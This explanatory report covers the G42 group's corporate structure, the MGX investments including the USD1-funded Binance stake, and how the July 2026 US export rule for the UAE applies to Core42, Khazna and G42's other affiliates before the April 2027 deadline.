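MGX also has stakes in the data company Databricks, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States.

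EnterpriseAM reported that MGX also invested in Khazna, G42's own data-centre company, alongside Silver Lake. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists Khazna among the holdings of Fund I. G42 kept control of Khazna. When Khazna proposed a data-centre venture with the Italian energy company Eni in July 2026, the notice to the European Commission described Khazna as "ultimately controlled by Group 42 Holding Ltd", according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission was notified of Khazna and Eni's proposed data centre joint* (2026).

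Money that outsiders invest through MGX can therefore end up in a subsidiary of one of MGX's founders. The cash went to Khazna for building data centres if Khazna issued new shares, or to G42 if G42 sold existing ones. Either way, Sheikh Tahnoon chaired both MGX, whose fund invested, and G42, which controlled Khazna. A high price would have favoured G42, and a low one the fund's investors. Silver Lake's participation offers only a little reassurance about the price, because Silver Lake is also a shareholder in G42.

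### Binance and World Liberty Financial

MGX's most controversial investment is the $2 billion it put into Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in March 2025. Critics mostly object that MGX paid in USD1, a stablecoin whose issuer promises to exchange each digital token for one dollar. The issuer is World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the family of US President Donald Trump.

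The choice of currency made little difference to MGX, which paid $2 billion either way, but it mattered a lot to World Liberty, because a stablecoin issuer takes in real dollars for its tokens, keeps them in reserve and earns interest on them until somebody cashes the tokens in. In May 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley, both Democrats, wrote to MGX and Binance to ask whether anyone connected to Trump or World Liberty had influenced the decision to use USD1. According to a second-hand summary by Ithildin, the senators' investigation estimated that the reserves could bring Trump entities up to $80 million a year, which would be a 4% return on $2 billion.

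According to Ithildin, World Liberty replied that MGX and Binance would have used ordinary foreign currency if USD1 had been unavailable. This supports the company on one point, because it suggests that the Binance investment did not depend on the stablecoin. But it also supports the company's critics, because if ordinary currency would have worked just as well, the president's family profited from a transaction in which it had no necessary part.

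In a separate deal in January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities. Ithildin describes Aryam as under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. Xiao and Edelman signed the agreement and later joined World Liberty's board, both while holding senior posts at G42. Nothing in Ithildin's account shows that G42 or MGX supplied the money.

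Critics in Congress have linked the World Liberty purchase to US decisions on chip exports to the UAE, and by February 2026 Warren was calling for the chip sales to be reversed. The order of events suggests a link but does not prove that anyone traded the World Liberty stake for the export decisions.

The two deals do create a more ordinary conflict of interest inside MGX. If the account of Aryam is right, investors linked to MGX's chairman already owned 49% of World Liberty when MGX paid Binance in USD1, World Liberty's currency. It is unclear whether that stake entitled them to any of the income from USD1. If it did, MGX's decision to pay in USD1 benefited them, and Mubadala and the fund's other investors had good reason to ask who made that decision.

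## Inception, Core42 and Khazna, and the question of US ownership, 2023 to 2026

Khazna builds and runs data centres, Core42 operates computing and cloud services inside them, and Inception makes AI models and products. A government department could use an Inception product that runs on Core42's servers in a Khazna data centre and deal with only one of the three companies.

Since July 2026 the United States has let G42 and Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a licence, but has not extended this permission to Khazna or Inception. The permission expires in April 2027, and G42 has considered selling a majority stake to Americans to keep its access to the chips.

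### Core42 and Inception

In October 2023 G42 merged three of its businesses into Core42: G42 Cloud, Inception and Injazat, an IT company it had acquired from Mubadala. For a while Core42 both made G42's models and ran its computers. By August 2024 Inception was again releasing models as a separate G42 company, though the terms of the separation are unconfirmed. Core42 is a subsidiary of G42, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

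Inception's best-known model is Jais, which works in Arabic and English. Inception released it in August 2023 with Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, and the American chip maker Cerebras. Good Arabic text is scarce online, so the developers also trained Jais on a larger amount of English text, because it could learn skills there that carry over between languages. Larger versions followed in 2024, and Jais 2 in late 2025. The same partners also made Nanda, a Hindi model, and Sherkala, a Kazakh one.

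### Khazna's owners

G42 claims that Khazna has more than 70% of the UAE's data-centre market. Part of that share came from a 2021 deal with the telecoms group e&, then called Etisalat. The two companies agreed to combine their data centres in Khazna, with G42 owning 60% and Etisalat 40%.

e& later sold its 40% for about $2.2 billion, which values the whole of Khazna at about $5.5 billion. If MGX and Silver Lake, which were minority shareholders by 2025, bought those shares, their money went to e&, not to Khazna or G42. Their present percentages are undisclosed.

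### The UAE-US AI campus

Khazna's largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). The campus is planned to include a 1 GW data centre, which is part of a technology partnership that the US and UAE governments agreed in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

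The 1 GW cluster is called Stargate UAE. Under the plan announced in 2025, G42 builds it and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, so Core42 does not have its usual role there. It is less clear who will own the chips. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring 200 megawatts (MW) online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Two months earlier, the US government had cleared G42 to buy chips, so G42 may be buying at least some of the hardware itself.

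That clearance was small beside the plans. The Commerce Department authorised 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, enough for a data centre of 100 MW, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that ratio the first 200 MW would need 70,000 processors and the full 1 GW cluster 350,000. Even the 100,000 a year that G42 had once asked for would take three and a half years to fill the cluster. (TNW describes the 35,000 as "systems". If each contains several processors, the clearance would go further.)

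Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026. Just Security reported that satellite images suggested construction was continuing, but that doesn't show how much of the campus was running. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE earlier in the year, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened the Stargate site in a video.

The war also weakens the business case. Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Two Just Security contributors modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding IT equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, building in the UAE would probably earn less than building in the United States.

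### The July 2026 export rule

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips, moved the UAE into a group that consists mostly of close US allies. BIS does not enforce a licence requirement on advanced chips for most countries in that group, but it still does for the UAE, except when the recipient is on a new approved list.

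The list has three parts, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the official text of the rule:

- **UAE government agencies**, but not state-owned corporations or the government's contractors.
- **Two Emirati entries.** One is Group 42 Holding Ltd, "including G42 Cloud Technology LLC". The other is Core42 Technology Projects LLC.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

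BIS mentions subsidiaries in the American part of the list but not in the Emirati part. The safer reading is that Khazna, Inception, Presight, M42 and Space42 are all unapproved, because BIS would not have needed to name G42 Cloud Technology or give Core42 its own entry if G42's approval covered its subsidiaries. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* likewise treats the names on the list as the only approved Emirati companies. G42 might argue that approving a holding company makes little sense unless the approval covers the companies it holds.

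MGX isn't on the list either, but BIS says it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that this statement doesn't authorise any transaction by itself. Each one still needs an application, which BIS can refuse.

### Who receives the servers and who uses them

A shipment to the UAE is exempt from the licence requirement only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the ultimate consignee as the main party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" them. The same party may be both.

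Suppose an American supplier sends servers to Core42, which installs them in a building it rents from Khazna. Core42 receives and uses the servers, so the supplier needs no licence. Khazna provides the space, electricity and cooling. It is not on the list, but it doesn't have to be if it is only the landlord.

Now suppose that Presight needs the same servers. The answer depends on how it gets access to them:

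| Arrangement | Ultimate consignee | End user | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core42 runs its own servers in a Khazna building | Core42 | Core42 | No |
| Khazna takes delivery and leases the servers to Core42 | Probably Khazna | Core42 | Probably |
| Core42 hands the servers over to Presight | Presight | Presight | Yes |
| Core42 keeps the servers and sells Presight computing time | Core42 | Core42, if BIS treats this as a cloud service | Probably not |

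The third arrangement needs a licence even though the servers may never leave the building, because the requirement covers transfers within the UAE as well as exports to it. G42's majority stake in Presight does not change this. The arrangement would still need a licence if Presight were running the servers for a UAE ministry, because the approval of government agencies does not cover their contractors.

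Several law firms support the strict reading of "all end users". Egan, Leiter and colleagues at Skadden (2026) tell exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* to check every end user, "not just the purchaser". Latham & Watkins gives the same advice in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026), but about a separate exemption that covers other sensitive goods and that G42 and Core42 cannot use. Squire Patton Boggs writes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that an unlisted Emirati company "gains nothing" from the country's new status. That is slightly too strong for a company like Presight, which may benefit indirectly as a customer of Core42.

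The law firm Covington notes that BIS wrote the exemption into the licence requirement for less powerful chips but did not amend the matching text for the most powerful ones. For those, the exemption rests on the list and on BIS's introduction to the rule. This omission makes Core42's legal position slightly less clear and does not help its sister companies.

The fourth arrangement is the hardest to classify. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to its export rules. On that view, Presight buys a service and Core42 remains the user of the chips. The argument is weaker if Core42 reserves a whole set of servers for Presight and lets Presight's staff run them, because Presight then seems to be the one that "ultimately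 uses" them. The supplier would be wise to ask BIS first.

### What happens in April 2027

Under the rule's official text, the approval of G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Egan and colleagues give 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on 14 July.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS says the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply again. The note attached to the list doesn't include this requirement. Under the note, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So even if G42 became a US company in March 2027, BIS would apparently still have to give notice before the deadline for the approval to continue. BIS could also extend the approval if G42 remained Emirati.

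Squire Patton Boggs and Morgan Lewis both note that BIS does not define what it means to become a US company. It could mean registering a company in the United States, moving the headquarters there, or selling most of the shares to Americans, and a company can do any one of these without the others.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced chip licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempted companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). If BIS applied that test to G42, the location of its headquarters would matter more than the nationality of its shareholders. But Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", so the two governments may have agreed on a stricter test.

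G42's fallback is to request an advisory opinion, as any other company in the UAE can. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. To have an answer by 6 April, G42 would have to apply by about 2 March, and preferably earlier, because BIS starts adding a company to the list only after approving it. BIS considers national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's record and ability to comply. Khazna could apply the same way, without waiting for G42 to change its owners.

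After an expiry, new deliveries would need a licence, but the note on the list does not require G42 to give up chips it already has. At Stargate UAE, if OpenAI or Oracle received and used the chips themselves, their own approvals, which have no end date, would cover the shipments. If Core42 received the chips, the supplier would need a licence after 6 April even if OpenAI were the only user.

### Talks about American owners

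By September 2026 the reported plans went beyond the sale of some shares that Al Bayan had described in July. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and G42 had made no final decision. A G42 representative said the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions. TNW named no buyer or price.

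Microsoft's and Silver Lake's stakes in G42 are undisclosed, so outsiders can't calculate how much more of the company Americans would need for a majority. Suppose, for illustration, that Americans now own 15 of every 100 shares. Existing owners would have to sell them just over 35 more to create an American majority. If G42 issued new shares to Americans instead, it would need to issue just over 70, since (15 + 70) ÷ (100 + 70) is exactly half. Only new shares would raise money for G42 itself, which it could spend on data centres.

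American investors could also own a majority of G42 without controlling it. Several US investors with 10% or 15% each might not vote together, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who reportedly controls G42, could remain its largest shareholder and its chairman. G42 could also sell shares with reduced voting rights. BIS has not given the definition that would determine whether it would accept such an arrangement.

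The effects would differ across the group. If Americans bought 51% of G42, and G42 still had the 68.5% of Presight that it held in September 2025, they would indirectly own about 35% of Presight (0.51 × 0.685). Presight's parent would then be American-owned, but others would hold most of the economic interest in Presight itself. If BIS moved G42 to the American part of the list, where approval extends to subsidiaries, Presight and Khazna could also receive chips without a licence. That would benefit the group more than an extension of the present approval.

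New American owners might remove the April deadline, but they couldn't stop a later administration from changing the list. The UAE's new status is an administrative decision that the United States can revise quickly, as Squire Patton Boggs notes. TNW is therefore only partly right to argue that American ownership is attractive because it is the only structure that doesn't need renewing.

### Does the rule make the chips more or less secure?

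Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the UAE's higher export status will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its UAE clusters, which American policymakers could use to check that nobody was using the chips in breach of US export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. He was defending his own government's policy, but a system that US officials can inspect is better evidence of compliance than a promise from G42.

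An article in Just Security argued against letting G42 obtain chips without licences. Earlier licences came with security and reporting conditions, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE. The article argued that those limits fell away once G42 no longer needed licences. It found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on the country's relations with China or Russia. It also warned that the US government would have less visibility and legal authority if someone tried to steal an advanced AI model from a data centre in the Gulf.

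BIS has since addressed part of the complaint about remote access. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and also covers later changes of use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS does not exempt companies on the approved list, so the rule should also bind Core42.

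The restriction has gaps. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so a data centre could still provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of roughly 760 of them. The restriction also applies only if the supplier knows about the prohibited use, and a customer can hide its ownership.

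The critics have a stronger case about oversight. A licence let the Commerce Department set conditions before each shipment and refuse the next one if G42 broke them. The April deadline restores some of that power, since G42 has to satisfy Washington again within nine months of the rule. But an approval without an end date, like those the eight American companies have, would remove the deadline too. G42's monitoring system would then matter much more, and it is unclear whether G42 would have to keep it running.
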